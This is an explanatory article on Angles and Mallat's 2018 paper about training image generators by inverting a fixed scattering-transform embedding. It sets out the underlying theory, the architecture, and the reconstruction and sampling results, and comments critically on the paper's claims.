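# Angles and Mallat's "Generative networks as inverse problems with scattering transforms"

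## What was known about image generators by 2017

*Generative Networks as Inverse Problems with Scattering Transforms* (2018) is a conference paper by Tomás Angles and Stéphane Mallat about neural networks that turn random numbers into images. The two leading kinds of image generator at the time, generative adversarial networks (GANs) and variational autoencoders (VAEs), each used a second network to train the generator. Angles and Mallat's main claim is that a generator can have most of the properties of both kinds without that second network. They chose the map from images to short codes in advance and trained a single network to reverse it.

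In Angles and Mallat's paper, a scattering transform applies a fixed cascade of wavelet filters, absolute values and local averages to a signal, and the inverse problem is to recover an image from its code. Physicists use "inverse scattering" for a different subject, working out what an object is like from how it deflects waves or particles.

### Three ways of training a generator

A generator is a neural network, written $G$, that takes a vector $z$ of random numbers and returns an image $G(z)$. The random numbers are usually Gaussian white noise, meaning independent draws from the same bell curve. The images should look like new examples from the same source as the training set, which might be photographs of faces. Nobody knows which noise vector should produce which face, so the generator has no known target image for each vector during training. One popular family of models avoids this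 problem by producing an image one pixel value at a time, but Goodfellow (2017) points out in *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* that this is slow. The methods relevant here produce the whole image at once.

A GAN puts an opponent in the place of the missing answer. In the scheme that Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced, a second network $D$, the discriminator, takes an image and outputs the probability that it is real. Training alternates. One or more steps make $D$ better at separating real images from generated ones, and then one step changes $G$ so that $D$ errs more often. Written as a game, this is

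$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_x[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_z[\log(1 - D(G(z)))],$$

where $x$ runs over real images and $z$ over noise. No real image enters the generator's own update. All its information about the data arrives through the discriminator, which has no further use once training ends.

The complaints about GANs were mostly practical. Goodfellow and colleagues warned that the two networks must be trained in step, because a generator trained too long against an outdated discriminator can map many noise vectors to the same image. Bojanowski, Joulin and colleagues wrote in *Optimizing the Latent Space of Generative Networks* (2017) that training depends heavily on the random starting point, the architecture and the settings, and that the resulting generator may cover only a few regions of the data (mode dropping). A GAN also has no built-in way to recover an image's noise vector, so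 anyone who wants it has to search for it. However, Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou reported in *Wasserstein GAN* (2017) that a different objective removed the need to balance the two networks carefully and made mode dropping much rarer.

A VAE learns to map images back to codes. Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, train the generator together with an encoder. For each training image, the encoder outputs the centre and spread of a small Gaussian distribution in the space of codes. The program draws a code from that distribution, and the generator rebuilds the image from it. The training objective adds a term that penalizes poor reconstruction to one that penalizes each distribution for differing from standard Gaussian noise. Without the second term, the codes could be anywhere, and new noise samples would mostly fall where the generator had no training. According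 to Angles and Mallat, the weakness of VAEs is that their images are blurry.

Bojanowski and colleagues came at the matter from another direction. They wanted to know how much of the GANs' success came from the adversarial game and how much simply from convolutional networks being well suited to images. So they kept a standard GAN generator and dropped the discriminator. In their method, Generative Latent Optimization (GLO), every training image $x_i$ gets its own vector $z_i$, and gradient descent adjusts the vectors and the generator's weights $\theta$ together:

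$$\min_\theta \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \min_{z_i} \ell(G_\theta(z_i), x_i).$$

Here $\ell$ measures the difference between two images, and each vector must stay inside a ball of radius one. GLO has no encoder, so it learns a table of vectors along with the generator, with one vector for each training image. For the CelebA face dataset, for example, the table has 202,599 vectors. Squared pixel differences gave blurry results, so GLO was also trained with a loss that compares images at several scales and penalizes slightly misplaced edges less. To make a new image, a single Gaussian was fitted to all the learned vectors, and a vector drawn from it was passed through the generator.

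GLO reconstructed its training images well. With the squared loss, its mean squared error on CelebA was 0.010, compared with 0.015 for an ordinary convolutional autoencoder and 0.030 for a GAN. Bojanowski and colleagues concede that the comparison is unfair to GANs, which are not trained to reconstruct images. They worked with images no larger than 64×64 pixels and did not claim to match the best results at larger sizes.

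Angles and Mallat raise a different objection to GLO, which is that moving in a straight line through its codes deforms the image less clearly than it does in a GAN. They give no measurement for this, and people were judging any difference by eye. Bojanowski and colleagues, however, describe faces that slowly rotate in their own interpolations.

### Straight lines between noise vectors

The standard for that judgement came from the deep convolutional GAN, or DCGAN. Radford, Metz and Chintala introduced it in *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks* (2015), after searching for convolutional architectures that made GAN training stable. Their generator takes 100 random numbers, drawn from a uniform rather than a Gaussian distribution, and enlarges them through four convolutional layers into a 64×64 image. GLO reused this design, and so did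 Angles and Mallat.

Radford and colleagues trained one DCGAN on about three million photographs of bedrooms. They picked nine random noise vectors and generated images at points along the straight lines between them. They did this partly to check for memorization, since a generator that had merely stored its training pictures might jump abruptly from one to the next. Instead, the images changed gradually, and all of them looked like plausible bedrooms. In one sequence, a room without a window slowly gained a very large one, and in another, what looked like a television turned into a window.

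They found a direction in the space of noise vectors that corresponded to the way a head was turned. They averaged the noise vectors of a few faces looking left and a few looking right, then took the line from one average to the other. Moving the noise vectors of other faces along this line turned their heads.

This behaviour is odd because the pixel-by-pixel average of two portraits is a double exposure with four eyes. A generator that maps the midpoint between two noise vectors to a realistic face has mapped a straight line to a curved path through realistic images. In *Deep Unsupervised Learning from Maximum Entropy to Deep Generative Networks*, a set of 2018 lecture slides, Mallat calls this a linearization of deformations and asks for its mathematical interpretation.

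"Deformation" describes some of the examples better than others. A turning head is close to a warp, since most features remain but move. But moving pixels can't make a window appear in a bare wall, so warping could explain only part of what Radford and colleagues saw.

### The trouble with the distance explanation

There was a standard account of why GANs work at all: training brings the distribution of generated images closer to the distribution of real ones, as measured by some distance. Goodfellow and colleagues derived it in two steps. Hold the generator fixed, and write $p_{\text{data}}$ and $p_g$ for the probability densities of real and generated images. The best possible discriminator is then

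$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_g(x)}.$$

When this is substituted into the game's objective, the generator has to minimize $-\log 4$ plus twice the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two distributions. That divergence measures how far each distribution lies from their equal mixture. It is zero only when the two are identical, so a generator that reaches the minimum has reproduced the data distribution exactly. In the Wasserstein GAN, the generator similarly minimizes the Wasserstein, or earth mover's, distance, which is the smallest average distance that probability mass must be moved to turn one distribution into the other.

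Both derivations assume a discriminator of unlimited power and, in effect, an unlimited supply of images. Real training uses a finite sample and is subject to the curse of dimensionality, which means that the amount of data needed tends to grow exponentially with the number of variables. Mallat's slides give the textbook example. If a probability density on $d$ variables is known only to change at a bounded rate, the number of examples needed to estimate it to within an error $\epsilon$ grows like $\epsilon^{-d}$. Halving the error then multiplies the number of examples by $2^d$, and for an image $d$ is the number of pixels, perhaps a million.

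*Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, by Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), proved that GANs do not escape this problem with either the Jensen-Shannon divergence or the Wasserstein distance, even though they only have to estimate a distance and not a whole density. The paper counts a distance as generalizing if its value on finite samples stays close to its value on the full distributions. In its counterexample, the real and generated distributions are the same Gaussian in $d$ dimensions, scaled so that a typical point lies at distance one from the centre. The true distance between them is therefore zero, and $m$ points are drawn from each. In high dimension, two independent points almost always lie about 1.4 apart, and the chance that a given pair is much closer shrinks exponentially with $d$. Unless $m$ is exponential in $d$, every point in one sample is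 therefore far from every point in the other, and the Wasserstein distance between the samples is at least 1.1. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between the samples is $\log 2$, its maximum, because two finite samples from a continuous distribution share no points. Blurring the samples with a little noise barely lowers it.

The Wasserstein distance measured on a sample can also underestimate the true distance. A generator that only reproduces its training images has a distance near zero from the sample, while its distance from the real distribution exceeds one. This can happen with any number of training images that is polynomial in the dimension.

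A Gaussian that spreads evenly in every direction is a hard case, and photographs may be easier. But the proof shows that minimizing one of these distances is not enough to guarantee that a GAN generalizes.

Angles and Mallat cite this negative result and conclude that the reason for the generalization is an open problem. The paper by Arora and colleagues has another half, though, which gives part of an answer. An actual discriminator is not an arbitrary function. It is a network with some number $p$ of parameters, and the quantity that training really works with is the largest gap such a network can produce between its average score on real images and its average score on generated ones. In its simplest form this "neural net distance" is

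$$d_{\mathcal{F}}(\mu,\nu) = \sup_{D \in \mathcal{F}} \left| \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu}[D(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\nu}[D(x)] \right|,$$

where $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of discriminators with the given architecture. It does generalize. A sample size of roughly $p \log p / \epsilon^2$ is enough to estimate it to within $\epsilon$. Networks of limited size offer only so many appreciably different discriminators, and a sample of that size gets the average score right for all of them at once. Arora and colleagues add that their negative result does not contradict the Wasserstein GAN experiments, since those used a distance of this weaker kind in practice.

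A small neural net distance does not guarantee diversity. By the same theorem, a discriminator with $p$ parameters cannot distinguish the real distribution from a collection of about $p/\epsilon^2$ images drawn from it, up to logarithmic factors. A generator that only cycled through such a collection would therefore win the game. Showing the discriminator more real images does not help, because the limit comes from its size. Leaving out constants and logarithms, a million parameters and a tolerance $\epsilon$ of 0.1 give a hundred million images. That is a large collection, and far more than the three million bedroom images in the DCGAN experiment, so on this rough count even the weaker guarantee would not have covered a training set of that size. Arora and colleagues suggest that even when a generator has not learned the true distribution, a small neural net distance might be enough to make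 its samples look realistic to people, if human vision resembles a network of moderate capacity.

By 2017, the open question was narrower than the one Angles and Mallat describe. Theory could explain why, given enough data, a generator whose images the discriminator can't distinguish from the training images would also pass the same test against unseen images, but not why generators produced varied and new images when nothing in the objective required it.

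Angles and Mallat extend the difficulty to VAEs, arguing that VAE training also relies on distances between distributions. This extension is their own, and it is less secure than the result for GANs because Kingma and Welling compute the penalty on the codes from a formula, one image at a time, rather than estimating it by comparing two sets of samples. However, the formula does not guarantee that the codes of all images together will follow a Gaussian distribution, which is the property Angles and Mallat care about. They argue that learning a stable map from images to Gaussian noise is intractable without strong prior information about images.

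Angles and Mallat therefore ask three questions in their introduction. Where do the deformations come from? What are the properties of the embedding $\Phi$, which maps an image to its code? And why do these methods seem to generalize despite the curse of dimensionality?

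## The 2018 method: a fixed embedding and a trained inverse

Fixing the embedding $\Phi$ in advance gives every training image $x_i$ a known code $\Phi(x_i)$, and so gives the generator a target image for each input. Angles and Mallat can therefore train $G$ by ordinary regression:

$$\hat{G} = \arg\min_{G \in \mathcal{G}} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \| x_i - G(\Phi(x_i)) \|_1 .$$

Here $\mathcal{G}$ is the set of networks with a given architecture, and the $L^1$ norm adds up the absolute differences between pixel values. Angles and Mallat preferred this norm to squared differences because others had reported better results with it on natural images.

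This formula contains no random noise vector. $G$ receives noise only after training, and no term in the loss measures whether $G$ turns noise into a realistic image. If $G$ does so, the reason is the choice of $\Phi$ and the architecture.

The method generalizes an old way of modelling data with a Gaussian distribution, which is to estimate a linear map that turns the data into white noise, invert the map, and feed new noise into the inverse. Angles and Mallat follow the same steps, but their map from data to codes is nonlinear, and they train a network to invert it.

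### Reconstructing new images and generating from noise

Angles and Mallat distinguish two ways the trained network can generalize. It generalizes over the codes if, for a random image $X$ from the source, the expected error $\mathbb{E}\|X - G(\Phi(X))\|_1$ is small and close to the training error, which means it also reconstructs images outside the training set. It generalizes over the noise if, for Gaussian white noise $Z$, the output $G(Z)$ behaves like a new sample of $X$.

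A network can reconstruct images well and still generate poor ones from noise. Suppose the codes had only two coordinates and all lay on a circle around the origin. The generator could reconstruct every image, including new ones, without learning what to produce from codes inside the circle. Gaussian noise with the same variance would put about a fifth of its points within half the circle's radius, where the generator could produce anything.

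The problem disappears if $\Phi(X)$ is Gaussian white noise, because $Z$ and $\Phi(X)$ then have the same distribution. $G(Z)$ and $G(\Phi(X))$ therefore have the same distribution too, and $G(\Phi(X))$ is close to $X$ whenever the network reconstructs new images well. The average reconstruction error is also an upper bound on the Wasserstein distance between samples and real images, measured in the same $L^1$ norm. This is because pairing each real image with its reconstruction is one way of moving the probability mass from one distribution to the other.

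This avoids part of the difficulty that Arora and colleagues found, because a test set of moderate size is enough to estimate an average error, though not the Wasserstein distance. But the argument holds only if the codes are jointly Gaussian in all their dimensions, which is hard to check from samples for much the same reason.

### What the embedding has to do

Gaussian codes are not enough, since a map that ignored the image and returned random numbers would produce them. The embedding must also keep different images apart. Angles and Mallat split it into two parts, $\Phi = A\bar\Phi$, where $\bar\Phi$ is a fixed nonlinear operator and $A$ is a whitening step that keeps only $d$ directions. With $P$ for the projection onto those directions, they require every pair of training images to satisfy

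$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\|x - x'\| \;\le\; \|P\bar\Phi(x) - P\bar\Phi(x')\| \;\le\; \|x - x'\|$$

for some constant $\alpha$. The upper bound stops the embedding from exaggerating small differences. The lower bound stops it from collapsing two images into one code, in which case $G$ could return only one picture for both and the loss would favour a compromise between them.

The last demand concerns warping, and it is meant to explain the smooth morphing seen in GANs. Let $\tau(u)$ be the displacement at position $u$, so that the warped image is $x_\tau(u) = x(u - \tau(u))$. The embedding is Lipschitz continuous to translations and deformations at scale $2^J$ if

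$$\|\bar\Phi(x_\tau) - \bar\Phi(x)\| \;\le\; C \left( |\nabla\tau|_\infty + \frac{|\tau|_\infty}{2^J} \right) \|x\|$$

for some constant $C$ and all images and warps. On the left is the change in the code. On the right, $\|x\|$ makes the bound scale with the strength of the image. The term $|\tau|_\infty$ is the largest distance that any point moves, in pixels, and dividing by $2^J$ discounts it. With $J = 4$, a shift of one pixel counts for one sixteenth. The term $|\nabla\tau|_\infty$ measures how fast the displacement changes from place to place, which amounts to the largest local stretching. A uniform enlargement by one per cent contributes 0.01, and sliding the whole image sideways contributes nothing to this term because every point moves equally.

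The inequality guarantees that slightly warping an image changes its code only slightly. Morphing requires something closer to the converse, that a slight change of code produces a slight warp. The inequality does not imply this, because a small change of code could equally well correspond to a small change of brightness. Angles and Mallat argue that small warps become nearly linear changes of the code, which makes it plausible that a straight line between two codes passes through the codes of intermediate warps, but they do not prove that the generator behaves this way.

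Angles and Mallat also want $\bar\Phi$ to follow translations, so that moving the image moves the array of coefficients. The generator's convolutional layers, which are supposed to undo $\bar\Phi$, have this property. Older Gaussianization methods, which repeatedly reshape the data one coordinate at a time, can make data Gaussian but need not respect translations or warps. This is one reason the paper does not use them.

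### Building the scattering transform

A local average, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average over a window about $2^J$ pixels wide, comes close to meeting these demands. Small shifts and warps barely change the result, and averages of many roughly independent numbers tend towards a Gaussian distribution. But averaging also blurs the image, so images that differ only in fine detail end up with the same code. *Group Invariant Scattering* (Mallat, 2011) introduced the scattering transform, which keeps the averaging but first converts fine detail into a form that averaging does not remove.

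The conversion first sorts the detail by size and direction. A Fourier transform would do this too, and the strengths of its waves don't change when the image moves. But enlarging an image by one per cent shifts every frequency by one per cent, which at very high frequencies is a large enough absolute shift to move a wave to quite different coefficients. Mallat shows that the resulting change grows in proportion to the frequency, so no single constant $C$ can bound it. Wavelets avoid this problem because their frequency bands widen as the frequency rises, so a one per cent shift leaves a wave in much the same band.

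Angles and Mallat use the Morlet wavelet, following Bruna and Mallat's *Invariant Scattering Convolution Networks* (2012). It is a plane wave multiplied by a Gaussian, with a small correction that makes its average exactly zero. Its values are complex numbers, whose real and imaginary parts form two ripples a quarter of a wavelength apart. Stretching the wavelet by powers of two and rotating it through $Q$ angles gives a family $\psi_{\ell,q}$, where $\ell$ indexes the scale and $q$ the angle. Convolving the image $x$ with one of these, written $x \star \psi_{\ell,q}$, measures at each position how strongly the image ripples at that scale and in that direction.

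Each wavelet averages to zero, so its coefficients do too, and averaging them directly would be useless. Taking their modulus (absolute value) first gives an average that carries information, as Bruna Estrach (2012) explains in *Scattering Representations for Recognition*.

A single wave in one dimension shows why. Let $x(u) = \cos(\xi u)$. Its average over a wide window is close to zero, whatever the frequency $\xi$. A complex wavelet $\psi$ that responds to $\xi$ but not to $-\xi$ gives

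$$x \star \psi(u) = \tfrac{1}{2}\hat\psi(\xi)\, e^{i\xi u}, \qquad |x \star \psi(u)| = \tfrac{1}{2}|\hat\psi(\xi)|,$$

where $\hat\psi(\xi)$ is the strength of the wavelet's response at that frequency. The coefficient on the left circles around zero as $u$ increases, and its average vanishes. Its modulus is constant, so averaging leaves it untouched. What survives is the fact that the signal contains a wave of about this frequency, along with the wave's strength. The positions of the crests are lost.

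The modulus also has a theoretical justification. Mallat notes that any linear operation on the wavelet coefficients that ignores translations must return zero, so a nonlinearity is needed. If the nonlinearity must also commute with warping, it has to act on each point separately. If it must also preserve the size of each value and never increase differences, the modulus is the only choice, up to a constant phase.

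Most images contain more than one wave in each band. Add a second, weaker cosine of nearby frequency, and the modulus is no longer constant. It rises and falls at the difference between the two frequencies, like the beating of two slightly mistuned strings. Averaging would erase the beat. The scattering transform therefore applies a second, coarser wavelet to the modulus, takes the modulus again, and averages that. Up to this second layer, the transform is

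$$S_J(x) = \Big[\, x \star \phi_J,\;\; |x \star \psi_{\ell,q}| \star \phi_J,\;\; \big||x \star \psi_{\ell,q}| \star \psi_{\ell',q'}\big| \star \phi_J \,\Big], \qquad 1 \le \ell < \ell' \le J,$$

with $\phi_J$ for the Gaussian averaging window of width about $2^J$. After averaging, the program keeps one value every $2^J$ pixels in each direction. The second wavelet is always coarser than the first ($\ell < \ell'$) because the modulus moves the signal towards lower frequencies, leaving almost nothing for finer wavelets to pick up.

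The second layer can distinguish images whose first-layer coefficients match. Bruna and Mallat show two such images, one with a few sharp features and the other a uniform texture. A third layer would add little. On a standard collection of photographs with $J = 4$, they found that the plain average held 61.5% of the energy (the sum of squares), the first layer 33.9%, the second 4.1% and the third 0.16%. They used a slightly different wavelet from the Morlet, but their figures make it reasonable for Angles and Mallat to stop at two layers.

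Mallat proved that the transform never increases the distance between two images and that it satisfies a slightly weaker deformation bound than the inequality above. His bound has a logarithmic factor on the stretching term and an additional term for how abruptly the stretching varies. Angles and Mallat omit both. The constant can absorb the logarithm for an image of limited extent, and the additional term is negligible for smooth warps.

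### Why the codes might be Gaussian

The argument for Gaussian codes uses the central limit theorem. Each scattering coefficient is an average over a window of width about $2^J$. If pixels more than $\Delta$ apart are independent, this window contains more independent pieces as $2^J/\Delta$ grows. Angles and Mallat conclude that $S_J(X)$ converges to a Gaussian distribution.

Angles and Mallat used a scale $2^J$ of 16 pixels. The approximation could be good if dependence died out after two pixels, since a window would then hold around 64 independent pieces, but it would hold only four if dependence lasted for eight pixels. Ziomek and Farrahi (2022), in *Modelling Nonlinear Dependencies in the Latent Space of Inverse Scattering*, object that in images of this size, points less than 16 pixels apart may depend strongly on each other.

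Faces and bedrooms raise a further difficulty because some dependence spans the whole picture. A dark room is dark in every averaging window, so averaging within windows does not remove the difference between dark rooms and bright ones. If the training images fell into two such groups, the averages would cluster around two centres instead of one.

The assumption suits textures better, since a texture looks statistically the same everywhere. Bruna and Mallat found that over a set of natural textures, the total variance of the scattering coefficients fell from 85% of the signal's energy at $J = 1$ to 26% at $J = 4$ and 2.5% at $J = 7$. So the averages vary less as the window grows, but this doesn't show that the remaining fluctuations are Gaussian, and they may not be if dependence fades slowly with distance. In *Central and Non-central Limit Theorems arising from the Scattering Transform*,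 Liu, Sheu and Wu (2020) proved that for one-dimensional Gaussian signals whose values remain correlated over long distances, the large-scale limit can be Gaussian or non-Gaussian, depending on how the wavelet responds to frequencies near zero.

### Choosing the scale and counting coefficients

A larger $J$ strengthens the central limit argument but loses information. According to one of Mallat's results, the scattering distance between two images never increases when $J$ increases by one, so images that were hard to tell apart can become harder to distinguish. Angles and Mallat describe the best $J$ as a compromise between Gaussian codes and well-separated ones, and they chose $J$ by counting coefficients.

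With $Q$ angles and $J$ scales, each colour has one channel for the plain average, $QJ$ for the first layer and $Q^2 J(J-1)/2$ for the second. Angles and Mallat used $Q = 8$ and 128×128 colour images, which have 49,152 pixel values each. Their formula gives the following sizes.

| $J$ | Channels per colour | Grid | Coefficients, three colours | Coefficients per pixel value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
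| 3 | 217 | 16×16 | 166,656 | 3.39 |
| 4 | 417 | 8×8 | 80,064 | 1.63 |
| 5 | 681 | 4×4 | 32,688 | 0.67 |
| 7 | 1,401 | 1×1 | 4,203 | 0.09 |

There are still more coefficients than pixel values at $J = 4$, but fewer at $J = 5$. Angles and Mallat therefore expected the transform to be invertible only up to $J = 4$, and they used that scale. Having more equations than unknowns does not prove that a solution is unique, but they report that numerical experiments support invertibility at $J = 4$.

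Whitening then removes most of the coefficients. From the training images, the program computes the mean $\mu$ of the scattering coefficients and their covariance matrix. It finds the 512 directions along which the coefficients vary most, measures each image's position along each direction, and divides by the standard deviation in that direction. The complete embedding is

$$\Phi(x) = \Sigma_d^{-1/2}\,(S_J(x) - \mu), \qquad d = 512,$$

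where $\Sigma_d^{-1/2}$ stands for the projection and rescaling together. The resulting 512 numbers are uncorrelated over the training set and have equal variance. That makes them white but not Gaussian: the coordinates of points spread evenly around a circle are uncorrelated too. Whitening only rotates, drops and rescales coordinates, so any Gaussian shape has to come from the averaging.

The division also weakens the guarantee about warping. It magnifies the directions in which images vary least, so the constant $C$ can be larger for the final code than for the scattering transform, by a factor of up to one over the smallest standard deviation kept.

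Reducing the output to 512 dimensions leaves one number for every 96 pixel values. A continuous map into so few dimensions must give the same code to many different images, so $\Phi$ has no inverse on the space of all images, even though $S_4$ may have one. Angles and Mallat checked that $\Phi$ still separates the training images. Before the rescaling, it shrank the distance between any two of them by at most a factor of five, and by less than three for 99.5% of pairs. Reducing further, to 100 dimensions, barely changed these bounds but lost some fine detail.

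$G$ has to produce one of the many images that fit a given code, and it can only do so by relying on what the training images have in common. If the code fixes the rough layout of a face but not the texture of the hair, the network has to fill in hair like that in the training images. Angles and Mallat say on a poster included in Mallat's slides that $\hat{G}$ would differ from $\Phi^{-1}$ even if $\Phi$ were invertible everywhere, because the training data, the architecture and the optimization procedure all shape the solution. The "inverse" in the paper's title therefore applies to a particular kind of image, and the same embedding with a different training set would give a different generator.

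### The generator and how it makes an image

The generator follows the DCGAN design, with 512 inputs instead of 100. Its first layer is fully connected, so every output depends on every input. It turns the code into a 4×4 grid with 1,024 channels, or 16,384 numbers. Angles and Mallat intend this layer to restore the mean and covariance that whitening removed. Only this layer can treat different parts of the picture differently, for instance by placing eyes above a mouth, because the later layers apply the same filters everywhere (apart from effects at the borders).

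Each of the next $J = 4$ layers enlarges the grid by bilinear interpolation and then applies learned 7×7 filters that combine all the channels. A final convolutional layer produces the image without enlarging it. After every layer, including the last, a rectifier (ReLU) sets negative values to zero. If each enlargement doubles the width, four of them take a 4×4 grid to 64×64, the size of DCGAN's images, but Angles and Mallat report 128×128 images. Reaching that size would take a fifth doubling, and they do not explain the difference.

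Angles and Mallat describe these layers as progressively inverting the scattering transform, which is a cascade of $J$ convolutions, each followed by a modulus. The correspondence is loose. The first layer outputs far fewer numbers than the 80,064 scattering coefficients, and the loss depends only on the final image, not on whether any intermediate layer matches those coefficients. Training uses Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, with its default settings.

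After training, making a new image takes a single pass through $\hat{G}$. The program draws 512 independent numbers from a standard Gaussian distribution and feeds them to $\hat{G}$, without using the scattering transform. To reconstruct an existing image $x$, it computes $\Phi(x)$ and feeds that to $\hat{G}$. To morph one photograph into another, it applies $\Phi$ to both and generates images from points along the straight line between the two codes.

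## What the 2018 experiments showed, and what they say about GANs

Angles and Mallat tested the method on three sets of 128×128 colour images: celebrity faces from CelebA, bedrooms from LSUN (a large collection of scene photographs), and Polygon5, which contains randomly coloured convex polygons with at most five corners. For each set, they trained on 65,536 images and tested on another 16,384. They call the results preliminary and did not tune the training settings.

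### How accurately the network rebuilds images

A fixed embedding makes it easy to compare new images with their reconstructions, which is awkward for a GAN. Angles and Mallat measured the match by the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels. For pixel values from 0 to 255 it is

$$\text{PSNR} = 20\log_{10}\frac{255}{e},$$

where $e$ is the root-mean-square difference between the pixel values of the original and those of the reconstruction. A higher PSNR means a smaller error. Three extra decibels halve the squared error, and six halve $e$ itself. The table gives their averages, with approximate values of $e$ worked out from them.

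| Images | Training PSNR | Test PSNR | Training $e$ | Test $e$ | Squared error, test ÷ training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polygons | 42.43 | 34.44 | 1.9 | 4.8 | 6.3 |
| Faces | 25.95 | 21.17 | 12.9 | 22.3 | 3.0 |
| Bedrooms | 21.77 | 18.53 | 20.8 | 30.2 | 2.1 |

A typical pixel value in a reconstructed test face is off by about 22 out of 255, and the squared error on test faces is about three times that on training faces.

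Angles and Mallat accept that the gap is a sign of overfitting, but consider it modest next to the differences between the three kinds of image. They grant that overfitting is bad for a model of a probability distribution, but argue that it is harmless in a memory for particular pictures. The comparison between kinds of image is a weak defence. Bedrooms are harder to rebuild than polygons, but that is little evidence of how well the network rebuilds new bedrooms. By their own definition, generalizing requires similar errors on new and training images, but on faces the typical error rises from 13 on training images to 22 on new ones.

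Bojanowski and colleagues report the same measure for 128×128 images from the same two photograph collections, which allows a rough comparison. Their simplest method is principal component analysis (PCA), which rebuilds each image as a weighted sum of 256 fixed pictures.

| Method | Faces, training / test | Bedrooms, training / test |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | 23.6 / 23.6 | 21.9 / 22.0 |
| VAE | 26.2 / 25.0 | 22.1 / 22.1 |
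| DCGAN | 23.5 / 23.5 | 20.8 / 20.9 |
| GLO | 26.4 / 26.4 | 22.0 / 22.1 |
| Generative scattering network | 25.95 / 21.17 | 21.77 / 18.53 |

On training images, the scattering network is within half a decibel of GLO and the VAE. On test images, it is more than two decibels worse than every other method, including PCA, even though PCA used half as many numbers.

The comparison isn't fair to the scattering network. Bojanowski and colleagues trained on about three times as many faces and more than forty times as many bedrooms. For GLO and the DCGAN, they also searched for the code that best reproduced each test image, whereas the scattering network used the code given by the embedding. Searching can make a large difference, judging by *Detecting Overfitting of Deep Generative Networks via Latent Recovery* (Webster, Rabin and colleagues, 2019). For a variant of GLO trained on 8,192 faces, with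 codes found by searching, the median squared error was only 1.2 times as high on new faces as on training faces. For an autoencoder trained on the same number of faces, with codes from its encoder, the ratio was 4.2. The scattering generator may therefore be able to reproduce new faces more accurately than its test score suggests, if given codes other than those the embedding assigns to them.

### The images made from noise

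Given random noise, the face network produces recognizable faces on blurred backgrounds. The polygon network produces coloured shapes that aren't quite polygons. The bedroom network produces smooth patches with most of the fine detail missing, which Angles and Mallat attribute to the complexity of the photographs and the network's limited memory.

Limited memory is a poor explanation for the flaws in polygons generated from noise. The network reconstructs new polygons with an error of about 5 out of 255, so it can draw them when it has the right code. More likely, the codes of polygons are not Gaussian white noise, so many noise vectors don't correspond to any polygon. PSNR may overstate the quality of the reconstructions, though, since a slightly bent edge affects few pixels.

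Angles and Mallat state that their generated images match those of VAEs and GLO in quality. They judged this by eye, reported no score for sample quality, and trained no VAE, GLO or GAN on the same images.

Karras, Aila and colleagues (2017) had already used a suitable score in *Progressive Growing of GANs for Improved Quality, Stability, and Variation*. They took small patches from real and generated images at several scales and estimated the Wasserstein distance between the two sets. They reported results for CelebA and for LSUN bedrooms at 128×128. At the finest scale, the score depends on the sharpness of edges, where the scattering samples are weakest.

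Karras and colleagues also set the standard for GANs at the time. At the same conference as Angles and Mallat, they presented 1024×1024 faces, with 64 times as many pixels as Angles and Mallat's, learned from 30,000 photographs. Their training starts with 4×4 images and gradually adds layers to both networks, so that the networks learn the broad layout before the detail. Mallat included some of these faces in his 2018 slides. The faces don't count against the scattering idea itself, because the architecture and the computing budget (eight GPUs for four days) were different too. Angles and Mallat conclude that their method reproduces most properties of GANs and VAEs, but it does not reproduce sharpness, the main reason for preferring a GAN to a VAE.

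The interpolations are more convincing. Shapes deform continuously from one image to the other while colours and brightness adjust. Angles and Mallat show this for all three kinds of image, with pairs from the training set and pairs from the test set.

### Whether the embedding explains the morphing

Angles and Mallat attribute the morphing to the embedding's Lipschitz continuity to deformations, which guarantees that slightly warping an image changes its code only slightly. Bojanowski and colleagues concluded instead that the convolutional architecture was probably responsible, because GLO's generator also rotated heads smoothly even though its codes have no such guarantee. GLO and the scattering network both use the DCGAN design, which could explain the morphing in both of them and in DCGAN itself.

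Changing the embedding while keeping the generator is one way to decide between these explanations. Angles and Mallat's poster, which Mallat reproduces in his slides, mentions "simple experiments" in which some embeddings did not lead to good samples and morphing, but it doesn't name the embeddings or give results. An embedding could fail for reasons unrelated to warping, for example because its codes are far from Gaussian, so the remark can't settle the question.

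Webster and colleagues ran roughly half of this experiment for another purpose. In their variant of GLO, each training image is given a random Gaussian vector that stays fixed throughout training. This is in effect a fixed embedding with Gaussian codes and no continuity, since two nearly identical faces get unrelated vectors. They report that fixing the vectors, instead of learning them as GLO does, did not harm reconstruction or the quality of generated images. However, they did not report interpolations, where continuity should matter most.

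Even if the scattering embedding causes the morphing in Angles and Mallat's network, GANs may morph for another reason. In *Deep Generative Networks as Inverse Problems*, the abstract of a 2018 talk, Mallat writes that such image generations "do not require to learn a discriminator or an encoder". The experiments support the claim that images can be generated without learning either, as far as the quality of the images allows, but they do not show what happens inside a GAN. GAN training involves no embedding, and nothing in it requires the generator to invert a map like the scattering transform.

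Extending the explanation to GANs would require testing it on GANs. A researcher could warp a photograph little by little, search for the noise vector that best reproduces each version, and check whether the vectors move gradually along a nearly straight line. Webster and colleagues searched for the noise vectors of warped faces in three GANs, but they measured how accurately the GANs reproduced the faces, not how the vectors moved.

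### The generator as a memory

Angles and Mallat also describe their generator as an associative memory. The code serves as an address, the weights hold mixed traces of all the training images, and the generator retrieves an image from its address. The memory is "content addressable" because the embedding computes the address from the image itself. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) also treats generative models as associative memories, to explain how one model can both recall old images and create new ones.

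When trained on 65,536 images, the network loses fine detail even when it rebuilds those same images. Angles and Mallat retrained it on only 256 images, and all the fine detail came back, although the network then did badly on new images. This shows that the short code does not cause the blur in the training images, because the network can produce full detail from each of 256 codes. Angles and Mallat conclude that the generator runs out of capacity. That is plausible, but they do not report trying a larger network or longer training, so the network may have had too little training on each image.

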